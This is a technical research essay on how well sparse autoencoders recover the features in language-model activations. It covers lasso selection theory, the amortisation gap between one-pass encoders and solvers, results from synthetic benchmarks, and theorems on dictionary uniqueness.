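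The detection limit is higher in directions where the residual is larger. Suppose that half of the Pythia residual's squared length lay in 50 of the 768 dimensions. The limit would then be about 0.17 for a feature direction inside those 50 dimensions, which is above the typical strength of 0.144, and about 0.04 for a direction outside them. A feature could therefore be missing from the code because it lies in a subspace where the residual is large, even though it is as strong as the features that the SAE detects.

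Some of the missing structure may also have a shape that a sparse code represents poorly. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found circular features in Mistral and Llama models. Such a feature occupies a plane, and its position on the circle carries the information. An SAE can only approximate the circle with separate directions. With 12 evenly spaced latents and one active at a time, the nearest direction is up to 15 degrees off, and on average 2.2% of the feature's squared length remains unexplained. With 24 latents, 0.6% remains. There is no correct number of latents, because the circle has no natural divisions.

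### Dense latents and opposite pairs

Sparse theory also assumes that each feature is usually absent. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studies latents that break this assumption by activating on 10% to 50% of tokens. Its figures for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B imply that a dictionary of 16,384 latents contains about 100 of these, and that an average of at least ten of them are active on each token.

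Sun and colleagues tested whether training creates these dense latents by removing the subspace they span from the activations and training a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. Removing a subspace spanned by the same number of sparse latents had no such effect, so the density comes from the activations.

Several dense latents have recognisable roles. Some vary with a token's position in the sentence or paragraph, some distinguish content words from function words, and some promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter. Others affect how uncertain the model's output is. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents they found, and suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

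One group of latents seems to follow whichever topic is active in the current text, which casts doubt on the idea that a latent has a fixed meaning. Sun and colleagues used these latents to steer the model's output and had a language model judge whether the result matched examples of the latent's activity. The judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

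Even when the subspace is real, sparsity may not identify the directions within it. If two variables are nearly always present together, a rotated pair of directions can describe them as well as the original pair. Sun and colleagues warn that dense latents may span the model's own dense features without matching any of them individually.

Most latents that activate on more than 30% of tokens have a partner pointing in almost exactly the opposite direction. Dorrell explains these pairs by solving the case of a single variable exactly. The L1 penalty penalizes the distance between each value and the decoder's offset, so when reconstruction is accurate, the best offset is the median. For the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the distances from the median, 2, add up to 6, while the distances from 0 add up to 10. An offset of 2 leaves values on both sides, and a nonnegative code needs a separate latent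 for each side.

The values 0, 0, 0, 1 and 4 have a median of 0, so one latent is enough. In general, a variable gets one latent if it stays at its minimum more than half the time, and a pair of opposite latents otherwise. At most half of the values can lie above the median, and at most half below it, which would explain why dense latents rarely activate on more than 50% of tokens.

Dorrell's calculation is for the L1 penalty, whereas Sun and colleagues observed the pairs in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, so the explanation applies to those SAEs only by analogy. It does fit another observation Dorrell cites, that the pairs disappear when the code may contain negative entries. Such a pair is therefore better understood as one variable that can be positive or negative than as two features.

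### What the lasso estimates when no sparse model is true

If activations contain dense variables, circles and directions missing from the dictionary, no sparse code is the true one. The lasso still has a well-defined target, the code that best balances approximation error against the penalty. Under conditions similar to restricted isometry, standard results guarantee that the lasso's error is not much larger than the best trade-off between accuracy and the number of active directions. This guarantee covers only prediction, so the directions that give a good approximation need not correspond to anything the model represents.

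Suppose a feature's direction is missing from the dictionary but has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each of two perpendicular directions that are in it. If only the missing feature is active, with strength 3, each of these directions has an inner product of 1.5 with the activation. With λ = 0.5, the lasso gives both a coefficient of 1, although neither of their features is present. Lowering λ makes these false activations larger, and raising it above 1.5 leaves the code empty.

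The number of active latents is also not always meaningful. If perpendicular features have strengths 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, no gap separates the important ones from the unimportant ones. The lasso keeps six of them when the penalty λ is 0.15 and fourteen when it is 0.07. Both codes are good summaries at their own level of detail, and the data give no reason to treat either as the true support.

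### A penalty that predicts well selects too much

Choosing λ by prediction error tends to select too many variables, as in Du's simulation. In *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann examined an ideal version of this rule, which uses the λ that gives the lasso its lowest possible prediction error. In a simple example, this λ selects the wrong variables with probability approaching 1 and typically includes many noise variables. A larger λ can select the right variables if further conditions hold.

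The Pythia figures show why the two aims conflict. Suppose that 40 features are active with strength 9.8σ (0.144 in the earlier units) and that each of the 4,096 entries of a nonnegative code has independent noise. The error in the table is the expected squared error of the whole code, in units of σ².

| λ | Error | True features found | False features selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.73σ (lowest error) | 210 | 40 | about 170 |
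| 4.08σ (detection limit) | 705 | 40 | about 0.1 |

Lowering λ from 4.08σ to 1.73σ reduces the shrinkage of all 40 true features. It also activates about 170 false ones, but their average activation is 0.4σ, so they add little error. In this case a reader could discard the false features by ignoring small activations, because every true feature is strong.

Hard thresholding removes most of the conflict when features are this strong. A threshold of 5σ would keep all 40 and almost no others, with an error of about 40. The conflict returns when features are weak. Including a feature of strength 2σ improves prediction by reducing its expected squared error from 4σ² to σ², but a threshold low enough to include it half the time would also include about 90 absent features.

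Starting with a large λ and lowering it until enough features have appeared does not avoid false selections either. Su, Bogdan and Candès showed in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* (2015) that false variables can enter before all the true ones have, even when the variables are independent and the true effects are strong. This happens because the lasso leaves out some true variables and shrinks the others while λ is high, and the signal left unfitted acts like additional noise.

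### Training at the wrong sparsity level

Too much sparsity can change the directions an SAE learns, whereas in ordinary regression, where the variables are fixed, it only causes the lasso to miss weak ones.

David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso demonstrated this in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) with synthetic data in which 11 features were active on average. They trained SAEs with 5, 11 or 18 active latents. With 11, the SAE learned the true features exactly. With 5, it mixed correlated features, which affected every latent. With 18, it also learned some mixtures, but many latents were correct.

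If the limit on active latents is too low, training can favor wrong directions. Suppose two perpendicular features each have strength 1 and occur together a quarter as often as each occurs alone. The SAE has two latents but can use only one per token. With the true directions, it reconstructs the single-feature tokens perfectly but loses half of the squared length whenever both features are present.

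Tilting the first latent 13 degrees towards the second feature reduces the total error by about a quarter. The tilted latent fits the combined tokens better and the first feature's own tokens slightly worse. Its cosine similarity is 0.97 with its own feature and 0.23 with the other. If the SAE could use two latents, the true directions would give zero error, so tilting would not help. *Sparse but Wrong* reports the corresponding effect for features that tend to exclude each other, in which the latents take on negative components of one another.

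The classical advice is to increase sparsity to avoid false selections, but an SAE with too few active latents learns mixed directions that no later selection step can separate. A researcher who is unsure how many latents should be active therefore has some reason to train with too many rather than too few. The evidence for this comes from a toy model, and a language model may have no single correct number of active latents, since the number of active features probably varies between tokens.

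Benchmarks are of limited help in choosing a sparsity level. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined the metrics in SAEBench, a widely used collection of tests. Two of them measure the effect of switching off latents related to a chosen concept. With 500 latents switched off, both scores fell as the SAEs trained for longer. Chanin also trained four similar SAE designs from three random seeds each, and on several metrics a different design scored best with each seed. A small improvement on such a metric is therefore weak evidence that one sparsity level is better than another.

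### Tests with known features

Two studies measure recovery in synthetic data on a larger scale than earlier toy models. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a benchmark with correlated and nested features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses independent features and far fewer dimensions. The last row of the table applies Wainwright's formula for random directions to each design.

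| | SynthSAEBench | Sanity Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 768 | 100 |
| True features | 16,384 | 3,200 |
| Active features, on average | 34 | 20 |
| SAE latents | 4,096 | 3,200 |
| Relations between features | Correlation and hierarchy | None |
| Dimensions the lasso would need | about 695 | about 344 |

In SynthSAEBench, two-thirds of the features form trees in which a child can be active only when its parent is, and siblings are never active together. Some features are active far more often than others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE with 15 to 45 active latents. To measure recovery, they used the average cosine similarity between latents and their matching true directions, and the F1 score, which is high only if a latent is active on most of the tokens where its feature is present and on few others.

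Matryoshka SAEs had the most accurate latents but reconstructed the activations poorly. They train nested dictionaries that must each reconstruct the activation alone, so the most common features tend to come first. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one at a time, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between features by reducing the number of dimensions, matching pursuit explained even more variance but recovered the features less well, because it was using accidental overlaps to fit the activations. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed about equally well.

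Allowing more active latents raised recall (the share of a feature's occurrences that its latent catches) and lowered precision (the share of the latent's activations that are correct). The SAEs' best F1 score across sparsity levels was about 0.88. Logistic regression probes trained on the true labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Since a linear readout could find these features reliably, the noise level does not explain the SAEs' lower score.

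Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the weakness lies in SAE designs and training, because the data satisfy the linear model by construction. But the SAEs also had only a quarter as many latents as there were features, so even a perfect set of 4,096 latents would have left the other 12,288 features in the residual. The two researchers chose this ratio because they think real dictionaries are also too small, but it means the score reflects limited capacity as well as design.

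In one experiment, when the strengths of the features varied more, the learned directions became more accurate, but F1 fell for every type of SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the fall to weak activations that are hard to distinguish from the interference of other features. This is what the beta-min condition predicts, with interference in place of noise. The result also shows that an SAE can learn a feature's direction well and still miss many of its occurrences.

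Korznikov and colleagues gave their SAEs as many latents as there were true features and set the target sparsity to the true average of 20 active features. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its fixed number of active latents per token allows fewer alternative solutions.

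In the other version, a few features were common and most were rare. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common. The distribution of frequencies largely explains this. The most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activations, and the most common 43% for about 99%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct well while missing most of the dictionary, and missing a rare feature may not visibly change the average error.

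The equal-frequency version, which Korznikov and colleagues describe as the simplest toy setting, is hard by the standards of variable selection. It has 20 active features among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. By Wainwright's formula, the lasso can select the right support at that size only when about five features are active, even if it knows the true dictionary. TopK's success shows that the directions can still be learnable when the lasso could not select the right support. The failures in this setting are a poor guide to how often recovery fails in a language model, where active features may be fewer relative to the number of dimensions.

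The two studies also differ on which design is better. Matryoshka SAEs did best in SynthSAEBench, where many features are nested, but badly in the other study, where all features are independent. The relevance of a ranking from synthetic data depends on the structure the researchers built in, and nobody knows which structure is closest to a real model's.

### Comparing trained dictionaries with random ones

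The true features of a language model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions in which part of the SAE stayed at or near its random starting values. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The probing test measures how well a single latent identifies a concept. The editing test measures whether swapping latents changes one fact, such as the country of a city, without changing others.

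| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder, frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder, frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines match trained SAEs, which is nearly true for some measures. In automated interpretability tests, the SAE with its decoder kept near its random start scored 0.88 and the trained SAE 0.90. But their own significance tests, across two models and three layers, favour the trained SAEs in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

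The most successful baseline is also only partly random. Each of its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees. That is enough to reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with any chosen feature, whereas a typical random direction in 2,304 dimensions has a similarity of about 0.02. The decoder can therefore learn a good deal about the features, even though it can't match any of them exactly.

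The frozen random decoder is a stricter control. It reconstructs much worse than the trained SAE and is worse at editing in layer 12, though their editing scores in layer 19 are close, at 0.49 and 0.51. Its probing score is only 0.03 lower. With 73,728 latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, so finding a latent that tracks a concept is weak evidence that the SAE has learned the model's own direction for it.

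## The gap between a sparse coding algorithm and a one-layer encoder

The guarantees for the lasso and basis pursuit apply to a code that a solver computes separately for each activation. An SAE's encoder has to approximate that code in a single pass, using the same weights for every input. This is called amortised inference, because training the encoder once replaces the optimisation that a solver repeats for each activation. The amortisation gap is the accuracy the encoder loses compared with a solver.

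### How a solver subtracts what is already explained

ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, is a simple way to solve the lasso. For nonnegative codes, it starts from z = 0 and repeats

z ← ReLU(z + ηDᵀ(x − Dz) − ηλ)

where η is a step size. Each step computes the residual x − Dz, raises the entries whose directions match it, and lowers every entry by ηλ.

Suppose two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6 and only the first feature is active, with strength 1. The activation's inner products with the two directions are 1 and 0.6. With η = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, ISTA proceeds as follows.

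| Step | Second direction's match with the residual, before the step | First entry, after | Second entry, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Limit | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0 |

The first step is a one-layer encoder with weights ηDᵀ and offset −ηλ, and it wrongly activates the second feature. By the second step, the first entry already accounts for most of the input's component along the second direction. The second direction's inner product with the residual is then below λ, so the second entry shrinks until it reaches zero.

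Matching pursuit selects the direction that best matches the residual, subtracts its contribution, and repeats. Here it selects the first direction at strength 1, and nothing remains. It is less accurate when both features are active. With strengths of 1 and 0.5, the inner products are 1.3 and 1.1, so matching pursuit assigns 1.3 to the first feature, which leaves only 1.1 − 0.6 × 1.3 = 0.32 for the second. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that it doesn't go back to correct the inflated first value. The lasso adjusts both entries together and returns 0.94 and 0.44, which differ from the true strengths only by the usual shrinkage.

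### Why one pass is not enough

A threshold on the inner products fails even for this pair. The inner product with the second direction is 0.6 when only the first feature is present, at strength 1, but 0.5 when only the second is present, at strength 0.5. A trained encoder can avoid this by using different weights. The weight vector (d₂ − 0.6d₁)/0.64 is orthogonal to the first direction, so its inner product with the activation equals the second feature's strength.

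This remedy stops working when there are more directions than dimensions. If the three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane are used as their own encoder weights, every active feature adds −0.5 times its strength to the readings of the other two. When one feature is active, ReLU removes the negative readings and the code is exact. When two are active at strength 1, both read 0.5. When their strengths are 3 and 1, they read 2.5 and −0.5, and the encoder misses the weaker one. The activation still determines both strengths, because each point in this plane has only one nonnegative code with at most two active features.

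*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that no choice of weights solves this problem. Suppose a ReLU encoder recovers every code with at most two active features. Let aᵢⱼ be the reading that feature j, at strength 1, produces in latent i.

- When feature i is active alone, latent i must return its strength, so aᵢᵢ = 1.
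- When features i and j are both active, latent i reads zᵢ + aᵢⱼzⱼ. This must equal zᵢ, so aᵢⱼ = 0.
- Repeating this for every pair makes the m × m matrix of readings the identity matrix, which has rank m.
- The readings are linear functions of a d-dimensional activation, so the rank is at most d, which is less than m.

The last two points contradict each other. ReLU can't help because it leaves positive readings unchanged. TopK also leaves the readings it keeps unchanged, so by the same argument a TopK encoder can't give exact strengths.

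The theorem requires exact recovery of every sparse code, and it applies even if the dictionary has only one more direction than the activations have dimensions and the errors are tiny. It therefore proves that a gap exists, but not that the gap is large. O'Neill and colleagues note that their result is compatible with earlier theorems, which show that a one-layer encoder can recover the support of most randomly drawn codes if its weights start near the true dictionary.

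Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, prove a related limit for noisy activations in which each feature is either present or absent. If a feature's direction partly overlaps another's, no function of a single weighted sum of the activation gives the correct probability that the feature is present. They illustrate this with wet grass, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. A wet roof makes rain more likely and the sprinkler therefore less likely, although it is not direct evidence about the sprinkler. Statisticians call this explaining away. How much to discount the evidence for one feature depends on the evidence for the others, and a single weighted sum can't represent both kinds of evidence.

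### How much better encoders gain

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on eight-dimensional synthetic data with 16 features, three of them active. They compared a one-layer encoder with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has at least one hidden layer, and with iterative solvers. Their recovery score is the average correlation between each true feature's activations and those of its matched latent.

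When the encoders trained directly on the true codes, the widest MLP scored about 0.1 higher than the one-layer encoder. The gap was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. When the methods received the true dictionary but not the codes, an iterative solver scored highest.

The result changed when the methods also had to learn the dictionary. Running a solver on a trained SAE's dictionary gave roughly the same score as the SAE's own encoder. Sparse coding, which used a solver throughout training, scored more than 10% higher. A solver seems to help most if the dictionary is already correct or if the solver is used to learn it.

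O'Neill and colleagues also trained three kinds of encoder (an SAE, an MLP and an iterative solver) on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small and had a language model explain 500 latents from each. They tested how well each explanation predicted where the latent was active. The median F1 score was 0.83 for the MLP and about 0.6 for the other two. The MLP's score is evidence against the worry that complex encoders produce uninterpretable latents. The result is weak evidence about solvers, because the solver was poorly tuned and reconstructed less accurately than the SAE. The explanations also relied on each latent's strongest activations, where the choice of encoder probably matters least.

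Solvers are much slower than one-layer encoders. Mendoza-Smith replaced the encoders of trained SAEs with orthogonal matching pursuit, which refits the strengths of all the selected features each time it adds one. With the smallest dictionaries, this raised the share of the language model's performance that the reconstruction preserved by 0.07 on Qwen2.5-3B and 0.12 on Llama-3.2-1B. But it processed only 13,000 tokens per second, compared with 1.8 million for the encoder.

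One-pass selection also has a counterpart in statistics, marginal regression, which ranks variables by their individual correlation with the response and keeps the highest. *Revisiting Marginal Regression* (2009) found that marginal regression performed comparably to the lasso over a range of simulations and tolerated more collinearity. A one-layer encoder could therefore work in principle, even though it can't be exact.

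### New combinations of familiar features

An encoder can learn which features usually occur together and use this as a shortcut. A solver uses only the activation and the dictionary, so unfamiliar combinations should affect it less. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on synthetic data in which the task was to decide whether the first feature's strength exceeded 0.5. The first feature occurred only with features from the first half of the dictionary during training, and only with features from the second half during testing.

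When FISTA (a faster version of ISTA) was given the true dictionary, accuracy on the new combinations was about 97% with anywhere from 50 to 10,000 features, so the task is solvable. DL-FISTA, which alternates between solving for the codes and updating the dictionary, reached 92% with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the raw activations. SAE codes did not consistently outperform the probe.

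Barin-Pacela and colleagues then kept each trained SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with FISTA. Recovery scores mostly stayed between 0.15 and 0.4, whereas DL-FISTA scored 0.75 to 0.95 when it could learn the dictionary. Tuning the penalty helped somewhat but left most of the gap. With 5,000 features, for example, it raised the score from 0.25 to 0.4.

The learned directions were the main obstacle, because no solver can recover the right features from a dictionary that doesn't contain them. With 5,000 features, the learned directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.2 to 0.35 to the true ones. The ReLU SAE activated about 120 latents per input, of which about one was correct.

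The large-scale version of this result is less informative than the comparison with 100 features. Its training set had 5,000 examples with ten active features each, so each of the 5,000 features appeared only about ten times, and DL-FISTA also failed to learn the directions at that scale. The comparison with 100 features is fairer because DL-FISTA's score rose to 0.98 with 1,000 examples. ReLU and TopK SAEs stayed between 0.35 and 0.45 even with 100,000.

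TopK is also an exception to the finding about encoders, since replacing the encoder can help a great deal when the directions are nearly right. With 100 features, TopK's directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true ones. FISTA on that dictionary scored about 0.87 on new combinations, roughly twice what TopK's own codes scored in the experiment on training set size.

A larger trained encoder is not a substitute for a solver. In a toy case with three features in a plane, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer to the encoder. The larger encoder recovered the pairs of features it was trained on almost perfectly, but when they tested it on the one pair left out of training, it assigned every activation to one of the training pairs.

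For language models, Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers on the codes for eight text classification datasets. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | DL-FISTA | SAE | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |

On Gemma, DL-FISTA beat the TopK SAE on all eight datasets and beat the raw activations on six. The differences are small, and the tests weren't designed to include new combinations. DL-FISTA also learns its own dictionary, so its lead may come from better codes, better directions, or both.

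### When stronger inference overfits

A more powerful solver can also find better ways to fit an activation with the wrong features. This probably explains why matching pursuit reconstructed activations well but recovered features poorly in SynthSAEBench, where the residual always contained features that no latent represented. The best match among 4,096 random directions would still explain about 2% of such a residual's squared length in 768 dimensions, and about 5% in 256. Matching pursuit therefore reduces its reconstruction error by activating latents whose features are absent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that this may be why simple encoders are so hard to beat. They see the same pattern of good reconstruction and poor benchmark scores in the SAEs that Chanin trained on Gemma 2 2B for *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (2025).

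A small amount of iteration may avoid the problem. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (Chanin, 2026) describes having the AI model Claude search for improvements on SynthSAEBench. Claude adapted LISTA, a 2010 method that turns the steps of ISTA into trainable layers. This and several other changes raised the best F1 score from 0.88 to 0.97, matching supervised probes. Using more than three steps increased explained variance but made the latents track the true features less well. Claude tuned the design on this one benchmark, and Chanin's results on language models were mixed.

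Nelson and colleagues also built a multi-step encoder, which repeats

z ← the k largest entries, by absolute value, of Sz + W(x − b)

five times, with a learned matrix S that lets latents suppress one another. The table compares it with a one-step encoder. Both versions allow negative entries and penalise overlap in the dictionary. Support agreement again measures how far two training runs activate the same latents.

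| Data | Encoder | Squared error | Support agreement, encoder | Support agreement, orthogonal matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, random directions | One step | 0.318 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| Synthetic, random directions | Five steps | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-160M | One step | 0.179 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Pythia-160M | Five steps | 0.148 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| DINOv2 | One step | 0.237 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
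| DINOv2 | Five steps | 0.191 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

On synthetic data, the five-step encoder almost eliminates the error and the disagreement between runs. On real activations it also reconstructs better, but the runs agree less. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the optimisation, since the encoder is clearly expressive enough. A flexible encoder may also fit the unexplained part of a real activation differently in each run.

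The newest evidence favours iteration. Vafaii and colleagues trained BeFOND, a sparse coding model with no encoder, which repeatedly updates its estimate of the probability that each feature is present. It recovered features better than standard SAEs on SynthSAEBench, and its lead grew as features overlapped more. On Gemma 2 2B, it was better at detecting concepts with single latents and at editing one fact without disturbing others. With 524,000 latents, it matched published SAEs at concept detection after about 6 million training tokens, while those SAEs were trained on 8 billion. BeFOND also updates the dictionary faster for rare features, so its success isn't due to inference alone, but its results do show that iteration need not cause overfitting.

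### The encoder's share of the failure

Comparing the encoder with a solver on the same dictionary is the clearest way to isolate the encoder's effect. In Nelson and colleagues' random synthetic data, switching from the one-step encoder to orthogonal matching pursuit raises support agreement from 0.49 to 0.91, so most of the instability comes from the encoder. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* supports this in theory, since a correct dictionary and perfect reconstruction still don't guarantee the right codes.

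On Pythia and DINOv2, by contrast, the solver's codes agree less between runs than the encoder's do. The encoder's limited power therefore can't be the main reason that supports differ between runs on real activations. The encoder's higher agreement doesn't show that it is more accurate, because two encoders can make the same mistake.

Replacing the encoder after training also understates its influence, because the dictionary was trained on the codes that the original encoder produced. On the random synthetic data, the five-step encoder raised the agreement between learned directions from a cosine similarity of 0.93 to 0.999. The encoder may therefore also have caused some of the wrong directions that Barin-Pacela and colleagues found. But in Korznikov and colleagues' equal-frequency test, a TopK SAE, which has a one-pass encoder, still learned 99.9% of the true directions.

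In a trained SAE, errors in reading out features whose directions the dictionary already contains thus come from the encoder. As a compromise, Barin-Pacela and colleagues suggest training an ordinary SAE and then computing the codes with FISTA. This is computationally feasible for the few thousand tokens behind a typical interpretability claim. If a latent becomes inactive when a solver recomputes the code, its original activation may have been interference from an overlapping feature. If it stays active, the encoder probably hasn't caused the activation, but the latent's direction could still be wrong.

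## When the learned directions are unique

A solver can correct the codes of a good dictionary, but it can do little if the directions are wrong. Training can find the right directions only if the data determine them uniquely and the algorithm finds them. Most of the classical theorems concern only the first condition.

### How varied supports pin down a direction

Put the activations of many tokens side by side as the columns of a matrix X, and their codes as the columns of Z, so that X = DZ. For any invertible m × m matrix M,

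DZ = (DM)(M⁻¹Z)

so the dictionary DM, with the codes M⁻¹Z, reproduces the data just as well. Sparsity removes most of this freedom, because M usually turns sparse codes into dense ones. Suppose that two perpendicular features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are never active together. The activation (3, 0) then needs one entry of 3. A dictionary rotated by 45 degrees needs two entries of 2.1 for the same activation, so the original dictionary is sparser.

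Sparsity can identify the true pair of directions only if the set of active features varies across tokens. If both features are active on every token, the true pair and the rotated pair each use two entries per token, so they are equally sparse. Requiring nonnegative codes narrows the choice to pairs of directions that enclose all the data, but many such pairs may exist.

If three features point along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the activations of tokens with only the first two features active fill the plane where the last coordinate is zero. The activations of tokens with only the first and third active fill the plane where the middle coordinate is zero. The two planes meet in the line of points (t, 0, 0), which is the direction of the feature they share, so we can find that direction without knowing the dictionary in advance.

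Hillar and Sommer (2011) turned this idea into a theorem in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most k directions, that every set of at most 2k directions is linearly independent (the spark condition), and that the data contain enough tokens for every possible set of k active features. Any other dictionary of m directions that reproduces the data with k-sparse codes must then equal the true one, up to the order and scale of its directions. Unlike an earlier theorem by Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, this one does not require the competing dictionary to meet the spark condition.

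The proof must work even though nobody knows which tokens share a support. There are C(m, k) possible supports, the number of ways to choose k features from m. If each true support has k × C(m, k) tokens, then at least k of them must also share a support in the competing dictionary, because that dictionary has at most C(m, k) supports. Those k tokens span the subspace of the true support, so both dictionaries generate the same subspaces. Two supports that differ in one feature share k − 1 features, and the spark condition ensures that their subspaces intersect only in the span of those shared features. Repeating the intersection removes one feature at a time until only the lines spanned by single features remain.

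### How much data the theorems need

In the running example (4,096 features, 40 active, 768 dimensions), there are about 10⁹⁶ possible supports, or sets of active features. The version of Hillar and Sommer's theorem that requires the fewest tokens needs 41 random tokens for each support, or about 10⁹⁸ in total, whereas Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) showed in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that far fewer supports are enough. For each feature, the supports that contain it only need to share no other feature. With 4,096 features and 64 active, we can arrange the features in a 64 × 64 grid and use each row and each column as a support. Each feature is then the only one shared by its row and its column, so these 128 supports are enough to determine the dictionary. But the proof still requires an astronomical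 number of tokens for each support, because it must cover every support a competing dictionary might use.

The theorem also holds when there are small errors, and the error in the directions grows in proportion to the noise. It also covers dictionaries that are somewhat too large. If the learned dictionary has 100 more directions than the true one, the grid design still guarantees recovery of 3,996 of the 4,096 true directions. If each feature instead belongs to 40 overlapping supports, the guarantee falls to 196.

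These numbers are probably so large because the proof needs many tokens with exactly the same support, and in the running example two tokens would essentially never have the same support. Getting enough variety among supports probably adds little. If supports are random, two that share a feature have only about 0.37 other features in common on average, so a handful of tokens would isolate the shared one. A proof that does not rely on repeated supports should need much less data.

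*Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) gives a uniqueness proof for square dictionaries, which have as many directions as dimensions. The proof uses the rows of Z instead of its columns. Each row holds one feature's strength on every token. If each feature is active on 5% of tokens independently, a mixture of two rows is nonzero on almost 10%, so the true rows are the sparsest nonzero combinations of the data's rows. About d log d random tokens are enough for the proof to work. It fails when there are more features than dimensions, because most of the true rows are then not linear combinations of the data's rows.

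They also give an algorithm that searches for these sparse rows by solving a series of linear programs. It needs about d² log² d tokens and works only with up to about √d active features. The answer is unique with up to a fixed fraction of d active features, but algorithms of this kind fail with high probability above roughly √(d log d).

*Sparse and spurious* (Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach, 2014) proves that, for overcomplete dictionaries with noise, the L1 objective has a local minimum close to the true dictionary when every activation is given its best code. The main condition is that cumulative coherence (the Babel function, or the largest total overlap between one direction and k others) is at most 1/4. The result does not require independent feature strengths, and it still holds with a limited share of outliers (activations that don't follow the model). But it doesn't show that this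 local minimum is the best one, or that training will reach it.

The table shows these results for d = 768, with m = 4,096 where the theorem allows it. The values omit unknown constants, so only their orders of magnitude are meaningful.

| Result | Dictionary | What it guarantees | Active features | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer | Overcomplete, no noise | Only one exact solution | up to 384 | 10⁹⁸ (for 40 active) |
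| Spielman and colleagues, uniqueness | Square, no noise | Only one sparsest solution | a fixed fraction of 768 | 5,000 |
| Spielman and colleagues, algorithm | Square, no noise | The algorithm finds it | 28 | 26 million |
| Gribonval and colleagues | Overcomplete, noise, outliers | A local minimum near the truth | at most 7 | 5 × 10¹³ |

The limit of 7 assumes the lowest coherence possible at this size. A random dictionary would satisfy the condition only with one feature active.

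Efficient algorithms with guarantees exist for overcomplete dictionaries. In *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015) gave the first that works almost up to the sparsity limit for incoherent dictionaries. That limit is at best about 15 active features in the running example. Arora and colleagues also remark that earlier algorithms with guarantees did worse in practice than simple alternating minimisation, which updates the codes and the dictionary in turn. Several of the provable methods that Gribonval and colleagues list start with a clustering step that puts the dictionary close to the true one, while an SAE usually starts from random directions.

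### A unique answer that training misses

An SAE can fail to find the true directions even when they are unique. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) generated 100,000 noiseless activations from 100 random directions in 80 dimensions, with five features active at a time. Such a dictionary satisfies the spark condition almost surely, and even the rarest feature occurs in more than 500 activations. A standard TopK SAE reached an average cosine similarity of only 0.48 with the true directions. An SAE that learned its latents in a fixed order, freezing them one by one, reached 0.81 and had less than a third of the standard SAE's reconstruction error.

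Neither SAE reconstructed the data exactly, so the uniqueness theorem does not apply to the directions they learned. The one-layer encoder may be part of the problem, but training can also get stuck at a suboptimal solution.

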